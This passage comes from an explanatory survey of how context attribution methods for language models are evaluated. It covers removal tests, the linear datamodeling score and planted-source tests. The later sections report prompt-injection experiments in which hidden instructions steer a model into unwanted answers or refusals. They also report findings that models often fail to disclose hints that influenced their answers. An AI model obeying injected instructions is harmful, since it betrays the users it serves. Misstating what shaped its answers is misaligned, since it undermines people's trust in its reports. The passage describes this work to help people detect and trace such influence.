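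The improvement varied a lot. With Qwen 3 8B on MorehopQA, a dataset of multi-step questions, adding the graph to a simple removal method lowered the RISE area from 0.305 to 0.230. With another base method on a fact-listing task, the area fell only from 0.185 to 0.184. Average improvements were between 11% and 16% in the three sets of results. The paper's headline 40% average gain comes from a different test, which checks whether the scores cover the sentences needed to solve a maths problem.

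### Comparing the rewritten answers

The tests so far hold the original answer fixed, so Pan and colleagues also remove the top $k$ sources, let the model answer again, and compare the new answer with the old one using BERTScore. BERTScore uses a separate language model to represent each token as a vector, matches tokens in one text with the most similar tokens in the other, and averages the similarities. A lower score means the answer changed more, which is a better result for the attribution method.

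The results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, with 40 calls per answer, were:

| | Drop, k = 1 | Drop, k = 5 | BERTScore, k = 1 | BERTScore, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMAB | 0.521 | 0.717 | 0.509 | 0.407 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.475 | 0.648 | 0.562 | 0.453 |
| ContextCite | 0.429 | 0.632 | 0.601 | 0.496 |
| Random | 0.024 | 0.103 | 0.803 | 0.703 |

Both measures rank the methods in the same order here. With 100 calls, the orders differed at $k=3$ and $k=5$, where CAMAB still had the lower BERTScore but KernelSHAP had the larger drop in answer probability.

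The random row suggests that BERTScore is quite sensitive to rewording. Identical texts would score 1, but removing one random sentence lowered the score to 0.803 while hardly changing the probability of the original answer. BERTScore can also miss changes that matter. If the model replaces "2011" with "2009" in an otherwise identical sentence, the score will still be high, although one of the two sentences must be wrong. For short factual answers, checking whether the fact itself changed would probably be better.

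### Keeping only the top sources

The opposite test keeps the top $k$ sources and removes everything else. If the method found what the answer depended on, the answer should remain likely. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues paired the two tests in ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. For an input $x$ and a selected part of it, $r$, they defined

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r \text{ alone}),$$

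where $p$ is the probability of the classifier's original prediction. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that little of the evidence was left outside $r$. For sufficiency, despite the name, a low number is good. If $r$ is sentence A from the example, comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. For methods that score every token instead of selecting a passage, ERASER averages over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%.

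The top-k drop is comprehensiveness measured in log-probabilities. Sufficiency on the same scale is the loss from keeping only the top $k$ sources. At $k=1$, Methods 1 and 3 lose 0.69 because both keep A, while Method 2 keeps B and loses 2.08. At $k=2$, Methods 1 and 2 lose nothing and Method 3 loses 0.69. This ranking has to match the one from the top-k drop because the effects of A and B add up on the log scale, so the loss from removing a set and the loss from keeping only that set always total 2.77, the effect of the whole context.

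The top-k drop and the keep-only test can disagree when the effects of sources aren't additive. For the answer that follows from P and Q combined, removing P and R gives a top-k drop of 3 at $k=2$, while removing P and Q gives a drop of only 2. But keeping only P and R loses 2, because the model can no longer draw the conclusion, while keeping only P and Q loses 1. Someone checking the answer would surely want to see P and Q, so the keep-only test gives the better score to the more useful explanation here. However, it changes the context much more drastically, and may leave the model with a few sentences that make little sense without their neighbours.

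### Pruning the context

Keeping only the top-scored sources may also improve a model's answers by removing irrelevant text, since language models often have trouble using information buried in a long context. In the ContextCite experiments, Llama-3-8B first answered from the full context. The researchers then scored the sources and had the model answer again using only the highest-scored ones.

They measured quality with the F1 score, which reflects how many words an answer shares with the correct one. On 1,000 examples each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, pruning raised the average F1 score. They tried keeping the top 2 to 16 sentences for HotpotQA and the top 8 to 128 for Natural Questions. For HotpotQA they kept the whole document around each chosen sentence, so the model saw more sentences than the number chosen.

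The top sources also helped the model verify its answers. When Llama-3-8B was prompted to judge whether its own answer was correct, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better if it was given only these sources instead of the full context.

The AT2 work repeats the pruning test on 4,000 HotpotQA examples, with passages as sources. Pruning with AT2 improved F1 more than pruning with averaged attention or ContextCite's procedure at 32 ablations. As an upper reference point, the researchers gave the models only the two passages the dataset marks as relevant, and the models did substantially better than with the full context.

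An improvement in F1 is good evidence that the scores are useful, but weaker evidence that they are faithful to the first answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a model can go wrong by relying on the wrong sources, or by misreading the right ones because of distracting text. Pruning can help with misreading, but if the model relied on the wrong sources, a faithful method will keep exactly those. In the GPT-4o example, it would keep the sentence about GPT-4's trillion parameters, and the model would probably repeat its mistake. A search tool that retrieved text about GPT-4o, without information about what the model used, might do better on this test.

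## The linear datamodeling score

The top-k drop depends only on which sources a method ranks highest. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) evaluates all of a method's scores by using them to predict how probable the answer will be after randomly removing some sources. If the scores are accurate, the answer should be more probable when more of the high-scored sources remain.

### From training data to contexts

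The idea comes from research on training data. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) studied how each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, affects a classifier's output on a given test image. They trained networks from scratch on random subsets of the training images and recorded the margin by which each network scored the correct label above the highest-scoring wrong one. Then they fitted a linear model, called a *datamodel*, to predict this margin from which images were in the subset. On new random subsets, its predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margin of networks trained on each subset.

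This required training 300,000 networks, each on a subset containing half of the images. At 17 seconds per network, training takes about 59 days on one high-end graphics processor.

In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) turned the same kind of prediction into a test for any attribution method. They were dissatisfied with existing tests because judging the top-scored images is subjective, exact Shapley values usually take too much computation to use for comparison, and success at a side task, such as finding mislabelled images, may depend more on the task than on the accuracy of the attributions. Their test adds up a method's scores for the examples in each subset and checks how well the sums predict the order of the outputs from models retrained on those subsets. They found that 100 to 500 retrained models were enough in practice.

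Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the test to contexts, with sources in place of training examples. The model stays the same, so each subset requires one forward pass instead of one training run. This also avoids the noise from training, which is partly random, so two networks trained on the same subset can behave differently. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) develops corrections to the LDS for this reason. Given the same subset of sources, a fixed language model assigns an answer the same probability every time, apart from tiny rounding differences.

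### The calculation

For one answer, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw $m$ random ablation vectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$.
2. For each one, remove the sources marked 0 and record the probability $f(v_i)$ of the original answer.
3. For each one, add up the method's scores for the sources that remain. This sum is the prediction, $\hat f_\tau(v_i) = \sum_j \tau_j v_{ij}$.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the probabilities and the predictions:

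$$\text{LDS}(\tau) = \rho\big(\{f(v_1),\dots,f(v_m)\},\ \{\hat f_\tau(v_1),\dots,\hat f_\tau(v_m)\}\big).$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which replaces every number with its rank and then computes an ordinary correlation between the ranks. Equal numbers share the average of their ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

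The example with sentences A, B and C has only eight subsets, so the calculation can use all of them. The table gives each method's summed scores, with ranks in brackets:

| Sentences kept | Probability | Method 1 (2, 1, 0) | Method 2 (1, 2, 0) | Method 3 (2, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.80 (7.5) | 3 (7.5) | 3 (7.5) | 3 (7.5) |
| A, B | 0.80 (7.5) | 3 (7.5) | 3 (7.5) | 2 (5.5) |
| A, C | 0.40 (5.5) | 2 (5.5) | 1 (3.5) | 3 (7.5) |
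| A | 0.40 (5.5) | 2 (5.5) | 1 (3.5) | 2 (5.5) |
| B, C | 0.10 (3.5) | 1 (3.5) | 2 (5.5) | 1 (3.5) |
| B | 0.10 (3.5) | 1 (3.5) | 2 (5.5) | 0 (1.5) |
| C | 0.05 (1.5) | 0 (1.5) | 0 (1.5) | 1 (3.5) |
| None | 0.05 (1.5) | 0 (1.5) | 0 (1.5) | 0 (1.5) |
| **LDS** | | **1.0** | **0.8** | **0.8** |

Method 1's ranks match the actual ranks in every row. For each of the other two methods, we subtract the mean rank of 4.5 from every predicted and actual rank, multiply the two differences in each row, and add up the products. The total is 32 for both methods. A perfect match would give 40, so both have an LDS of 32/40 = 0.8.

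Their errors are different, though. Method 2 is wrong only when exactly one of A and B remains, because it ranks contexts with B above those with A. Method 3 gives B no credit, so it predicts no change when removing B halves the probability, and a change when removing C has no effect. Someone looking for the most important sentence would prefer Method 3, while someone who wants useless sentences to score zero would prefer Method 2.

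### What ranks leave out

The LDS depends only on order, so the sizes of the scores hardly matter. Scores of (20, 1, 0) or (1.01, 1, 0) would also get a perfect 1.0 in the example, although A's real effect on the log-probability is three times B's. A high LDS is therefore no evidence that a source with twice the score had twice the effect. Testing that requires measuring the prediction error, as Ilyas and colleagues did for their datamodels.

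An advantage of using ranks is that researchers don't have to agree on a scale, because probabilities, log-probabilities and log-odds all put the ablations in the same order. They would have to agree on one to use ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Computed on log-probabilities over the same eight subsets, Pearson correlation is 0.99 for Method 1, 0.71 for Method 2 and 0.85 for Method 3. Method 3 now scores higher than Method 2 because it gives the most credit to A, which has by far the largest effect.

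Ranks also make tiny differences count as much as large ones. Suppose only one sentence in a long context matters, and a method correctly gives it a score of 1 and every other sentence a score of 0. Removing an irrelevant sentence still changes the answer's probability very slightly, so the actual probabilities are all different while the predictions take only two values. Even if every context with the important sentence ranks above every context without it, the LDS can't exceed about 0.87 when half the contexts contain that sentence, because the method doesn't predict differences that no user would care about.

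A method that gives every source a positive score can lose much more. Suppose only one sentence in a 42-sentence context matters, and it gets a text-similarity score of 0.9 while the others get 0.3 each. This method would have the best possible top-k drop at $k=1$. But if each sentence has an even chance of being kept, the correlation between the summed scores and the presence of the important sentence is only 0.42, because the sum mostly reflects how many other sentences remain.

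This problem disappears if every ablation keeps the same number of sources, since the extra 0.3 per sentence then adds the same amount to every sum. Park and colleagues defined the LDS with subsets of a fixed size, and *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, uses the same definition. ContextCite and AT2 instead keep or remove each source independently, so the number kept varies. Attention weights and gradient norms are never negative, so this choice may lower their LDS even when they rank the sources well.

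### The number of ablations

A context of 42 sentences has about 4.4 trillion subsets, so in practice the LDS is estimated from a sample of them. The estimate can be badly off when the sample is small. For example, Method 2 would have an LDS of −1 if it were tested only on a context with just A and one with just B, but +1 if it were tested only on the full context and one with just C.

If a method's scores have nothing to do with the answer, its LDS on a single answer varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m-1}$, which is 0.18 for 32 ablations, 0.10 for 100 and 0.045 for 500. Averaging over many answers reduces this noise. With 32 ablations for each of 400 unrelated answers, the standard deviation of the mean would be about 0.009, so a dataset average can be quite precise even when the scores for individual answers are not.

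### How much of the context to remove

When each source has an even chance of being kept, a typical ablation removes half of the context. With 42 sentences, about 96% of ablations keep between 15 and 27 of them, and only about one in 4.5 million removes five or fewer sentences. So the LDS almost never tests the small removals that the top-k drop uses, or a context close to the one the user had. It also relies heavily on the model producing sensible output when much of the text is missing.

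Removing this much means that each source is absent from about half of the ablations, which gives plenty of data on its effect. If each source instead had a 90% chance of being kept, and the answer depended on two sources, both would remain in 81% of the ablations. Most of the LDS would then come from ranking contexts in which the answer was about equally likely.

Removing each source independently with probability 1/2 also makes a linear surrogate easier to fit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a statistical result that the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$, where $k$ is the number of sources that matter and $d$ is the total number of sources. For the same $k$, going from the 42 sentences of an average HotpotQA context to the 872 of the longest TyDi QA context would less than double the number of ablations needed.

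However, removing half of the context can be too much when an answer needs many sources at once. If it needs five, all of them remain in only 1 of 32 ablations. Nearly all of the LDS then comes from comparing contexts that are already missing some of the needed sources. A method could score well by ranking these correctly, without predicting what happens when a single source is removed from the full context.

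Kernel SHAP, the method that estimates Shapley values with a linear surrogate, weights ablations very differently. For an ablation that keeps $|v|$ of $d$ sources, the weight is

$$\pi(v) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|v|}\,|v|\,(d-|v|)}.$$

The binomial coefficient in the denominator cancels out the huge number of medium-sized subsets. For 42 sentences, this changes where the weight falls:

| Ablations | Share under even-chance sampling | Share of Kernel SHAP weight |
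|---|---|---|
| Remove 1 to 5 sentences | 0.00002% | 28% |
| Keep 15 to 27 sentences | 96% | 15% |
| Keep 1 to 5 sentences | 0.00002% | 28% |

Kernel SHAP therefore gives far more weight to contexts close to the original, but it gives the same weight to contexts with almost nothing left. An experimenter who cares mainly about small removals would want only the top row.

The choice can change which method scores higher. In the example, suppose the experimenter uses the full context and the three contexts that each lack one sentence. Method 1 still scores 1.0, but Method 2 now scores 0.78 and Method 3 only 0.50. Method 3 wrongly predicts a fall when C is removed and no fall when B is removed. Method 2 correctly predicts a fall for A and for B, and gets only their order wrong.

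Ilyas and colleagues use a thought experiment to describe a similar trade-off for training data. If the random subsets keep most of the images, a datamodel for a typical picture of a plane on a blue sky may give very little weight to any single image, because enough similar pictures always remain. Smaller subsets would reveal the combined effect of those similar pictures, but could make it harder to isolate a few images that matter a great deal for an unusual picture. In their experiments, different sampling rates were better for predicting the effects of different kinds of removal.

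Their results also give some reason to think that predictions learned from large removals can carry over to small ones. A datamodel fitted to random halves of CIFAR-10 predicted the effect of removing 10 to 1,280 deliberately chosen images, at most 2.6% of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The top-k results for ContextCite also suggest this. ContextCite learns from contexts with about half the sentences missing, yet it finds sentences whose removal alone lowers the probability. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, it did so better than Kernel SHAP's weighting.

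It would still be better to measure the LDS at more than one rate. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) does this for image generators, keeping 25%, 50% or 75% of the contributors, with 100 held-out subsets at each rate. For contexts, a rate of 90% or more would also be useful, if there are enough ablations to measure the smaller changes in probability reliably.

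### When effects add up

The LDS predicts the effect of a set of sources by adding up their scores. According to Park and colleagues, most training data attribution methods assume that importance is additive, either explicitly (Shapley values, datamodels) or through an approximation. But if the real effects are far from additive, even the best possible scores will have a low LDS.

Because only ranks count, the effects just have to add up on some scale that preserves the order. A and B meet this condition even though their effects don't add up in raw probability. The condition fails when an answer needs two sentences together. Suppose the model can draw a conclusion only from P and Q combined, and either sentence alone is as useless as neither. The answer is then likely in one of the four possible contexts and equally unlikely in the other three. The best possible scores are equal for P and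 Q and give an LDS of 0.82. They can't reach 1 because their sums rank a context with one of the sentences above a context with neither.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out a related limitation: the LDS can't distinguish between patterns of dependence that lead to identical scores for the individual sources. For example, suppose a model has to work out someone's age from four sentences, two that each give the year of birth and two that each give the current year. All four are equally important, so they should get equal scores. Of the six ways to keep exactly two sentences, four provide both years and two don't, but the summed scores are the same for all six. In two of the paper's experiments, with 8 and 12 items, a linear model's predictions had rank correlations of only 0.341 and 0.032 with held-out outcomes.

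Sentences in real contexts often behave more simply. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about the weather in Antarctica, whose answer depended mainly on two of the context's 98 sentences. When they removed sentences at random, the answer's probabilities formed four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences remained. On the log-odds scale, the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone. They also found that linear surrogates fitted to 256 ablations made broadly accurate predictions on randomly selected examples from CNN DailyMail, Natural Questions and TyDi QA.

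This is encouraging, but it's not clear how far it generalises. Ilyas and colleagues admit that they have very little justification for why a linear model should predict the outcome of training a neural network. For contexts, a linear model may work partly because most statements depend on few sources, which leaves less room for interactions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linearity to break down when many sources contain the same information. The lower LDS they found with single words as sources is also consistent with this explanation.

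### Results for ContextCite and AT2

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured the LDS in the same experiments as the top-k drop, and ContextCite again matched or beat the other methods with only 32 ablations. It also did so on Mistral-7B and against additional baselines, including *attention rollout*, which follows attention through successive layers instead of averaging it.

Trinh and colleagues later compared ContextCite with three other methods. Their LDS results for Llama-3-8B were:

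| | TyDi QA | HotpotQA | CNN DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

ContextCite has an advantage here because it learns from the same kind of random ablation that the LDS uses. Its lead was much smaller with the larger Qwen3-32B. ContextCite scored 0.90, 0.77 and 0.85 on the three datasets, while AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, scored 0.88, 0.75 and 0.84. For that model, at least, the effects of removing single sentences predicted the effects of removing half the context almost as well as a surrogate fitted to predict them. This suggests that interactions between sentences were not strong.

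ContextCite scored lowest on HotpotQA of the three datasets with every model. This may be because HotpotQA's questions require facts from different documents, as with P and Q. But combining facts is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ContextCite scored even lower with Llama-3-8B on MS MARCO (0.83), a dataset of web search questions.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in AT2's LDS as in its top-k drop. Its LDS was consistently higher than that of averaged attention and gradients, and comparable to that of surrogates fitted separately to each example, which they regard as a kind of upper limit for AT2. The result also held when DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, wrote out its thoughts before answering and the sources included parts of those thoughts.

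AT2 reaches this level with much less compute per answer. Training takes roughly 64,000 forward passes (32 ablations for each of 2,000 examples), but scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single pass. Training maximises the Pearson correlation between summed scores and log-odds under random ablations, an objective very close to what the LDS measures. However, what AT2 can learn is limited because attention weights reflect only the direct effects of tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that they miss the effects of interactions between tokens.

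### Checking a single answer

The average LDS over a dataset doesn't show whether the attribution scores for one answer are accurate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that users of ContextCite set aside a few ablations, fit the surrogate without them, and calculate the LDS on the ones set aside. A low LDS is a reason not to trust the attribution.

The check needs ablations that weren't used to fit the surrogate. With 98 sentences and only 32 ablations, an unrestricted linear model has more weights than data points and can usually fit all 32 perfectly, so its LDS on them would be 1 even if the scores were meaningless. This kind of overfitting can outweigh the benefit of much more data. Ilyas and colleagues found that a datamodel fitted to 300,000 networks without a penalty on the weights predicted new subsets worse than one fitted to 10,000 with a well-chosen penalty.

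An LDS computed from a few held-out ablations is only a rough estimate. With ten ablations, useless scores would get an LDS above 0.33 about one time in six by chance. Using 32 cuts the standard deviation of the LDS for useless scores from 0.33 to 0.18, but doubles the total compute if the attribution itself used 32 ablations.

A low LDS doesn't identify the problem. There may have been too few ablations to fit the surrogate, the sources may interact, or the answer's probability may hardly depend on the context. A high LDS doesn't guarantee that the top-scored source is the right one. Method 2's LDS was 0.8, computed over all eight subsets and so free of sampling error, but a user who read only its top-scored sentence would have read B instead of A.

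## Tests with planted sources

Removal tests provide no independent record of which source the model relied on. An experimenter can create a partial record by adding a sentence to the context that states something no other source states. If the model's answer changes to match, the experimenter knows that the added sentence caused the change. A good attribution method should rank that sentence first.

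### The design

The test has three steps:

1. Insert a *planted source* that should change the answer in a recognisable way, such as an invented fact or an instruction to give a particular wrong answer.
2. Run the model, and keep the case only if the answer changed as intended.
3. Score the sources for the new answer, and check where the planted source comes in the ranking.

*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of kept cases in which the planted source has the highest score. *Top-3 accuracy* is the share in which it is among the three highest. If there are several planted sources, researchers usually report precision and recall instead. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of planted sources and $\Omega$ the $K$ sources that the method scores highest. Then

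$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\Omega \cap \Gamma|}{|\Omega|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\Omega \cap \Gamma|}{|\Gamma|}.$$

Suppose A is the planted sentence in the earlier example. Methods 1 and 3 rank it first and pass the top-1 test, while Method 2 fails. If A and B are both planted and $K=2$, Methods 1 and 2 have precision and recall of 1, and Method 3 has 0.5 for both.

The value of $K$ limits the scores that even a perfect method can achieve. With $K=5$, precision can't exceed 0.2 if there is one planted source, and recall can't exceed 0.5 if there are ten. Results are therefore comparable only if $K$ and the number of planted sources are the same.

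Unlike the top-k drop and the LDS, tests with planted sources don't use an ablation to compute the final score, so they are less biased toward methods that learn from ablations.

### Shortcuts planted in text classifiers

Tests with planted evidence are older than context attribution. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted made-up tokens in the training data of classifiers for film reviews and toxic comments. They added 20% more examples to each dataset, and in those examples the tokens determined the correct label. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the harder versions, either a token determined the label only if a second token was also present, or the order of two tokens determined it.

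They then checked that the classifiers used these shortcuts. On test examples where only the planted tokens predicted the label, the classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data did no better than chance. Such strong evidence would be hard to get for a large language model, because the model would have to be retrained for every test.

Methods that did well on the easy shortcut, a single token, did worse on the harder ones, which involved two tokens. In an LSTM, an older type of network, multiplying gradients by the input found the single token every time. On long film reviews, its precision fell to 0.35 when the label depended on two tokens. LIME, which ContextCite is based on, had a precision of at least 0.98 for single tokens in BERT when it used 3,000 altered inputs. For the two-token shortcuts, its precision ranged from 0.59 to 0.88.

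Bastings and colleagues also measured how far down the ranking one has to go to find all the planted tokens. Two gradient methods had similar precision on one task (0.56 and 0.60), but the average depth was 13 tokens for one and 21 for the other. The method with the average depth of 21 often ranked one token of the pair high and the other much lower.

### Injected instructions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could find instructions that someone had hidden in the context to change the model's answer. They used three sets of cases, with sentences as sources:

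| Model | Injected text | Cases | Top-1 accuracy | Top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Handwritten | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | Machine-optimised | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | Machine-optimised | 91 | 98.8% | 100% |

These are good results, since a random guess among a hundred sentences would be right 1% of the time. According to the paper's main text, ContextCite ranked the injection first more than 95% of the time for both handwritten and optimised text, but in the table this is true only for Llama-3-8B. Pooling all 133 cases gives about 95%, but more than two thirds of them come from the Llama set. The 85% is also slightly off, since 18 hits out of 22 would be 82% and 19 would be 86%. With only 20 handwritten cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%.

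In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini followed an injected instruction to mention 10-ball in an answer about a Japanese pool player. Most of the answer still came from the article, and ContextCite ranked the injected sentence in the top three but not first. The test counts this as a top-1 error, although it may well be the correct ranking for the answer as a whole.

In another case, the injected text was meant to make the model refuse to summarise an article about a town in New York. The model refused, but ContextCite gave its top score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the model refused even without the injected text, so ContextCite was apparently right and the experimenter was wrong to assume that the injected text caused the refusal. Running the model without the injected text can reveal such errors.

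### Several planted texts in a long context

Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on much longer contexts, averaging about 10,600 to 18,400 words. They inserted the same instruction at five random places, divided the context into 100-word passages, and counted a passage as planted if it contained any part of the instruction. In a second experiment, they added five false texts per question to a large database, and a search system retrieved 50 texts from it for the model. Every method had to name five sources.

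The results for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset from each experiment were:

| | Instructions (MuSiQue): precision / recall | False texts (Natural Questions): precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| Each text alone | 0.94 / 0.77 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 / 0.55 | 0.82 / 0.82 |
| Model's own citations | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
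| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.24 / 0.24 |
| Gradients | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.11 |

"Each text alone" scores a text by how probable the answer is when that text is the entire context. Leave-one-out does badly because deleting one of the five planted texts leaves four others that produce the same answer.

TracLLM's recall of 0.77 on MuSiQue is close to the maximum for a method that names only five passages. Its precision means that about 4.7 of those five were planted. Together, the precision and recall imply about 6.1 planted passages per context. There are this many because an instruction can straddle two passages. Even if all five chosen passages were planted, recall couldn't be much above 0.82.

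The size of the sources has a similar effect. In their technical report, Wang and colleagues give TracLLM's precision and recall as 0.84 and 0.70 for 100-word passages but 0.57 and 0.99 for paragraphs. The lower precision doesn't mean worse attribution, because TracLLM found nearly all of the planted paragraphs. There were only about three per context, so most of its remaining picks had to be wrong.

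The number of planted texts also affects how methods compare. With five planted instructions, TracLLM and scoring each text alone both had an average recall of 0.79 over three datasets. With one instruction, TracLLM's recall was 0.93 and the simpler method's was 0.84. A method that does well when each planted text works by itself can still miss most texts that work only in combination. When Wang and colleagues planted pairs of texts that changed the answer only together, scoring each text alone had a recall of 0.14 for instructions and 0.36 for false texts, compared with 0.95 and 0.91 for TracLLM.

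*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) improved on TracLLM by using attention weights. It averages only the highest weights within each text and repeats the calculation on random subsets of the context. On HotpotQA, it raised both precision and recall from 0.80 to 0.95 and cut the time per answer from more than 100 seconds to about 10.

### How conspicuous the planted text is

Wang and colleagues also tried plain text similarity on MuSiQue. It reached a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.61, about the same as ContextCite, without using any information about the model that wrote the answer. The planted instruction names the wrong answer, so a search for text resembling the answer often finds that instruction. A high score on this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a method measures influence.

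The difficulty of a test also depends on the rest of the context. Liu and colleagues measured how well different scores separate useful documents from padding. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen useful document scores higher than a randomly chosen padding document. When the padding came from unrelated queries, similarity measures were nearly perfect. When it consisted of documents on the same topic that didn't contain an answer, the AUC of two similarity measures dropped by more than 0.5, to chance level, while that of leave-one-out changed by only about 0.01. Planted-source tests should probably include such documents routinely, since an instruction hidden in a Wikipedia article stands out more than one relevant paragraph among many on the same topic.

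### Invented facts

A gentler test is to plant an ordinary statement instead of an instruction. Wang and colleagues did this with 100 invented questions whose answers appeared only in planted statements, for example that the secret ingredient of a perfect pizza is pear slices. They avoided real facts and common knowledge, so the model was unlikely to know the answers from training. This matters because Trinh and colleagues found that existing attribution methods fail when the context overlaps with what the model already knows.

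The researchers planted each statement three times in a context of about 10,000 words or tokens (the paper gives no unit) and applied TracLLM only when the model's output contained the right answer. TracLLM again picked five passages, with a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.63. Removing those passages cut accuracy from 76% to zero, which is good evidence that the model had needed them. Results were almost the same when the researchers used three different statements per question.

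Synthetic datasets can provide many more such cases, but they don't all provide the same kind of ground truth. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) choose sentences from a context and have a language model write a question and answer that those sentences support. The pairs are useful for training small attribution models, but the experimenter knows only which sentences support the answer, not which ones another model will use to produce it. Other recent benchmarks, including *DataDignity* (2026) and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), plant invented knowledge through further training, so they test attribution to training data instead of the context.

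Altering a fact in a planted source helps test whether the model used the source's content. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026), which studies how AI agents come to succeed on tests, compares three conditions: no added source, an added source with the correct value, and the same source with a matched incorrect value. If the answer changes to match the value in the source, the model used the content. If the answer changes in the same way whichever value the source contains, the added text may have affected it for another reason, such as by making the context longer. A test with only the first two conditions can't distinguish between these explanations.

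### Planted text that shouldn't get credit

The tests so far check whether a method finds a source that mattered. Researchers can also plant text that shouldn't matter and check whether the method wrongly credits it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Wallat and colleagues, did this for a model's own citations. After the model answered and cited its sources, the researchers added the cited statement to random documents and ran the model again. The model cited these documents in 116 of 936 cases (12%).

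Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They copied four words of an answer into a passage that the model hadn't cited for it. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead. On questions from Natural Questions, the model switched its citation to the altered passage for 52 of 371 statements (14.0%). On three other datasets, the rate was between 2.9% and 14.8%.

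Their main addition is a control without the planted words, which makes a large difference. In one version of the test, they planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. That looks very bad, but the rate was even higher, at 100%, without the planted words. They also advise against keeping only answers in which the planted words reappear, because the model had originally written those words itself and repeated them in 60% to 74% of answers with nothing planted.

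The test assumes that a passage containing only the four words deserves no credit. The model gave the same answer without those words, so it didn't need them, but it may still have used them on the second run. The assumption is therefore harder to establish than the change in citation.

### Hints and self-attribution

*Did the Model Use That?*, an October 2026 study, tests for both kinds of error. The researchers gave models a question with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, either right or wrong. The hint was a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a software tool's output, or one of several other types, depending on the experiment. The model then had to state whether its answer depended on the hint.

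To find out whether it did, the researchers removed the hint and sampled four more answers. Let $c$ be the number of these that matched the hint anyway. The label is

$$\text{influence} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the original answer matches the hint and } c \le 1,\\ 0 & \text{if it doesn't match, or } c \ge 3,\\ \text{unscored} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An *omission* is failing to mention an influential hint, and a *false attribution* is crediting a hint that wasn't influential. *Balanced accuracy* is one minus the average of the two error rates. A model that always or never credits the hint scores 0.50.

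Eleven frontier models had a balanced accuracy between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Nine of them acknowledged 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its balanced accuracy was only 0.53. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55% of the influential suggestions and credited 23% of the others, which gives 0.66. Fine-tuning four smaller open models on corrected statements raised their balanced accuracy to between 0.85 and 0.90.

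The study also shows that wrong hints can easily make a test too simple. A rule that credits the hint whenever it matches the answer uses no information about the model beyond that answer. It still scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on wrong hints, because a model rarely gives the suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced it. On correct hints, the rule scored near chance with the Qwen models. Any test that plants a distinctive falsehood allows the same shortcut.

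The labels are less certain for borderline cases. Suppose the model's answer matches the hint, but it would have given that answer half the time without the hint. With four reruns, the hint has a 31% chance of being labeled "influential", a 31% chance of being labeled "non-influential", and a 38% chance of going unscored. A hint can also be labeled non-influential even though the model used it, for example if it reinforced an answer the model would have given anyway, or prompted the model to correct the hint.

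### Clear cases and shared credit

Evaluators have to keep only the cases in which the planted text changed the answer, because otherwise there is no change to explain. But this can make the sample very unusual. ContextCite's second set kept only 22 of 1,000 attempts. Successful injections are the right cases to study for an investigator who already has a suspicious answer, but they are less representative of ordinary answers, where several sentences may each make a small difference.

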